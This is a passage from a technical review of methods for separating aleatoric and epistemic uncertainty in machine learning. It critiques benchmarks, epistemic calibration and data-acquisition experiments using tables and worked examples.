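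The experiments combined three kinds of prior (Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small neural networks), four noise patterns, two patterns of training data and 13 tables. This made 312 combinations, each repeated ten times. The target for the aleatoric estimate was the known noise variance. The main target for the epistemic estimate was the posterior variance plus the *deployment gap*, which is the squared distance between the method's prediction and the posterior mean.

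The aleatoric estimates were more accurate than the epistemic ones. Rank correlations with the target ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The two best methods for both types were VLGP, a variational form of Gaussian process, and SNGP-Het, a version of SNGP that also estimates noise. SNGP-Het reached 0.65 on the epistemic target.

This is the best evidence so far that a distance-based method can estimate epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't extend to every distance score. The main comparison did not include DUQ or DDU, and Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance were only references in the wine test. Rank correlation also doesn't measure scale, so multiplying all of a method's estimates by ten would not change its result.

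The design may also have favoured distance-based methods. In half of the tasks, Wizgall and colleagues sorted the inputs by Mahalanobis distance from the mean and took no training examples from the outermost fifth. The region without data was therefore always far from the mean, whereas in practice there can also be gaps in the middle of the data. Methods also did better when the true function came from a prior like their own, which helped Gaussian processes in a third of the tasks. Neither advantage seems to explain the whole result, because the best and worst methods were the same under all three priors and the ranking changed little between the two patterns of training data.

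The benchmark also tests whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates are more entangled than they should be. Some correlation is expected, because a model learns less from noisy labels. The true noise and the posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The last two columns below give the excess entanglement for two epistemic targets, one that is the posterior variance alone and one that also includes the deployment gap.

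| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess, posterior variance alone | Excess, with deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Evidential regression | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| NGBoost-NIG, a boosted-tree method | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

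Most of these correlations are far below the 0.78 or more that Mucsányi and colleagues found. A likely reason is that regression models can estimate noise with a separate output, whereas a classifier derives both estimates from the same class probabilities. The excess is larger with the deployment gap because the methods mostly track posterior variance.

The deep ensemble's uncertainty estimates were less entangled than those of SNGP-Het or VLGP, but its epistemic estimates matched the target less closely. A test of separation therefore has to measure accuracy as well as entanglement.

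I don't consider the methods' weak agreement with the excess risk relative to the true function a flaw, because even a perfect learner would score poorly on this target. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian, with variance 1 at one input and 4 at another, and the learner predicts the posterior mean at both. The error will still be larger at the input with less uncertainty about 30% of the time, by chance.

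### Does preserving distance improve the estimates?

SNGP-Het did much better than ordinary deep kernel learning, which reached a correlation of only 0.38 with the epistemic target. Only SNGP-Het uses spectral normalisation, but the two methods also approximate the Gaussian process differently, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

Wizgall and colleagues retuned eight neural network methods with spectral normalisation and, as a control, with strong weight decay, which penalises large weights but isn't designed to preserve distance. Spectral normalisation raised their measure of distance preservation by 0.21 on average, and weight decay by 0.01.

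Four of the methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from the features of a single network. Spectral normalisation raised the correlation between their estimates and the epistemic target by 0.10 to 0.11, and weight decay raised it by at most half as much. Spectral normalisation did not change the quality of the epistemic estimates from ensembles and dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions.

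Postels and colleagues found no reliable benefit from such constraints on images, and suspected that the reliance on Euclidean distance was the reason. Euclidean distance may be more informative for tabular data, where two rows that are close in every variable usually describe similar cases. Under a smooth prior, they also have similar labels.

### Epistemic calibration

The tests so far need either artificial labels or many annotators. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a criterion that needs only ordinary labels. *Epistemic calibration* requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, as ordinary calibration does, but separately for each second-order distribution $\Psi$ that the model can output:

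$$P\big(Y=1\mid \Pi(X)=\Psi\big)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Psi}[\phi].$$

Here $\Pi(X)$ is the model's second-order distribution at input $X$, and $\phi$ is one class probability drawn from $\Psi$. For an ensemble, this means collecting all the inputs that receive the same set of probabilities and comparing the share of positive labels with the average probability. Suppose that an ensemble of two networks gives only two sets of outputs, equally often:

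| Networks' probabilities | Mean | Variance | Share of positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 80% |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 60% |

The ensemble's average prediction is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because 70% of all labels are positive, but it is not epistemically calibrated, because neither row has 70% positive labels.

Hoarau proves that if a model is epistemically calibrated, its spread adds no information about the label beyond the mean. In the example, both rows would need a 70% share, so knowing an input's row would not help predict its label. Therefore, if an ensemble's spread helps find wrong predictions among inputs with the same mean, the ensemble is not epistemically calibrated.

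Despite the theorem, a calibrated spread may still show where more data would change the predictions. Calibrated predictions can also be biased at individual inputs. For example, the inputs in one group could have true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, which average to the predicted 0.7.

To measure departures from the condition, Hoarau uses an equivalent form. In each group, the average squared distance between the networks' probabilities and the share of positive labels should equal the variance of those probabilities. If $c$ is the share and $\mu$ the mean, then

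$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Psi}\big[(c-\phi)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}_{\phi\sim\Psi}(\phi)+(c-\mu)^2 .$$

The variance cancels out of the condition, so the two sides differ by $(c-\mu)^2$. This difference is 0.01 in both rows of the example, even though one variance is four times the other. If half of the labels are positive, a model whose mean prediction is 0.5 for every input passes, whether all its networks output 0.5 or half output 0 and half output 1. Hoarau presents the criterion as a test of the epistemic estimate, but it tests whether the mean prediction is right in each group, not whether the amount of spread is.

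### Why the distance scores ranked last

Hoarau applied the criterion to nine methods on CIFAR-10. He compressed the images with an autoencoder, turned the ten classes into ten yes-or-no tasks and grouped similar predictions into 100 bins. The errors below are averages of his rounded figures for the ten tasks.

| Method | Epistemic calibration error |
|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 0.144 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.086 |
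| Distance to class centroids | 0.067 |
| Random forest | 0.039 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.024 |
| Laplace approximation, deep ensemble, dropout, DropConnect | 0.01 or less |

The three scores based on distance or density came last, but they don't produce a distribution over class probabilities. Hoarau had to create one by treating each score as the variance of a normal distribution around the predicted probability. He acknowledges that this "does not reflect the intended semantics of these methods" and includes the three scores only as an illustration.

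The conversion probably explains the whole result for the likelihood score. This method classified at least 99% of handwritten digits correctly, with an ordinary calibration error of 0.01. At that accuracy and calibration error, the average of $(c-\mu)^2$ can't exceed about 0.03, but Hoarau reports an epistemic calibration error of 0.14.

This could happen if he drew the random values separately for each image. Suppose a bin contains 100 images, each with a variance of 0.14. Averaging the sampled predictions over the images reduces the variance to 0.0014. The calculation compares this with the reported 0.14, giving an error of almost 0.14 even if the mean prediction is exactly right. The ranking would then depend mainly on the units of each score.

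Hoarau also mapped the centroid score on a simple problem with two overlapping classes. The score was highest in the corners of the plane, far from both class centres, but the measured error was not high in all of them. This doesn't prove the score wrong either, because a prediction can be right by luck in a region without data.

### Adding examples or adding measurements

*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) uses interventions instead. Its main hypothesis is that more training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more kinds of measurement (modalities) reduce aleatoric uncertainty. In medicine, a system might start with a patient's record and then add blood tests and microbiological cultures.

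Their procedure begins with a conformal prediction set, a list of classes designed to contain the correct class with a chosen probability. If the list has only one class, the system accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it compares the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty estimates. If the epistemic estimate is at least as large, the system labels more training examples similar to the patient. If the aleatoric estimate is larger, it orders the next kind of measurement for that patient.

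Training a deep ensemble on more hospital data led to fewer rejections for epistemic uncertainty, as the hypothesis predicts. This is evidence of separation only if the aleatoric estimates also stayed close to the true noise, which nobody knows for real patients.

An extra measurement can't increase the noise on average, but it can for an individual patient. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain record have a disease, so the variance of the diagnosis is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. A blood test is positive for 20% of these patients, half of whom have the disease, and negative for the rest, all of whom are healthy. The variance becomes 0.25 after a positive result and 0 after a negative one, an average of 0.05 across these patients. An aleatoric estimate should therefore rise after a positive test.

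Measuring an extra input variable can also increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more parameters to estimate from the same number of examples. In linear regression with $p$ input variables, $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average variance of the predictions at the training inputs is $\sigma^2 p/n$. With 10 variables, 100 examples and noise variance 1, this is 0.10. If ten more variables lower the noise variance to 0.8, the variance of the predictions rises to 0.16, so a test that requires the epistemic estimate to stay the same would mark a correct estimate as wrong.

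Distance scores respond to these interventions differently from other uncertainty estimates. The table applies to scores computed from rescaled inputs or fixed features, so labels can't affect them.

| Intervention | True noise | Data uncertainty | Mahalanobis score | Distance to $k$-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many examples | Unchanged | Falls by about 90% | About the same | Falls by 21% in ten dimensions |
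| Twice the label noise | Doubles | Doubles | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Ten more input variables | Falls or stays the same on average | Often rises | Average rises by 10 | Usually rises |

The Mahalanobis score hardly changes with more data because it measures a point's position relative to the distribution, which stays the same. Neighbour distance falls, but far too slowly. Both scores rise with more variables, which may be the right direction, but they rise because there are extra dimensions, regardless of how hard the new variables are to learn from.

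The scores also can't be used directly in the procedure, because Hoarau and colleagues assume that the two uncertainty estimates are on comparable scales. A Mahalanobis score in a 512-dimensional feature space averages about 512, while the entropy over ten diagnoses can't exceed 3.3 bits. The system would therefore keep requesting more training examples and never order a blood test. A distance score would first have to be converted into an expected error, as described earlier.

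### Which sources does each test isolate?

No test covers noise and all five sources of epistemic uncertainty.

| Test | Sources it isolates | Sources it mixes together | Sources it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among annotators | Noise, approximately | None | All five epistemic sources |
| Known posterior | Noise and the uncertainty left by limited data | Approximation error, estimation bias and procedural uncertainty, in the deployment gap | Concept shift |
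| Epistemic calibration | None | Any errors that make the mean prediction wrong for a whole group | Errors that cancel within a group, and shifts after the test |
| More training examples | None | Data uncertainty, procedural uncertainty and estimation bias, which can all fall | Approximation error and distributional uncertainty |
| More kinds of measurement | None | Noise and several epistemic sources, which can change in opposite directions | Distributional uncertainty |

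The uncertainty left by limited data is close to data uncertainty but not identical, because a posterior variance also contains some bias, as the earlier example with four measurements showed. The known-posterior test includes covariate shift in the tasks where the outermost training inputs are missing, but it has no separate target for the shift.

Procedural uncertainty is the source that these tests neglect most. The retraining study by Jiménez and colleagues did separate it from data uncertainty, but at the cost of training hundreds of networks. The known-posterior benchmark could do so more cheaply. If one retrained a method with many seeds on the same training set, the deployment gap would split into two parts:

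$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[(\hat f_\gamma-m)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat f_\gamma)+(\bar f-m)^2,$$

where $m$ is the posterior mean, $\hat f_\gamma$ the prediction with seed $\gamma$, and $\bar f$ the average over seeds. If two seeds predict 0.6 and 0.8 and the posterior mean is 1.0, the average gap of 0.10 consists of 0.01 from the seeds and 0.09 from an error that both networks share. The benchmark's ten repetitions can't supply this split, because each one uses a new function and a new training set.

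The shared error still combines approximation error with estimation bias. Since the true function is known, one could estimate the approximation error by training the same architecture on a very large number of noiseless examples and measuring the remaining error. This would give only an upper limit, because training may not find the best network the architecture can represent.
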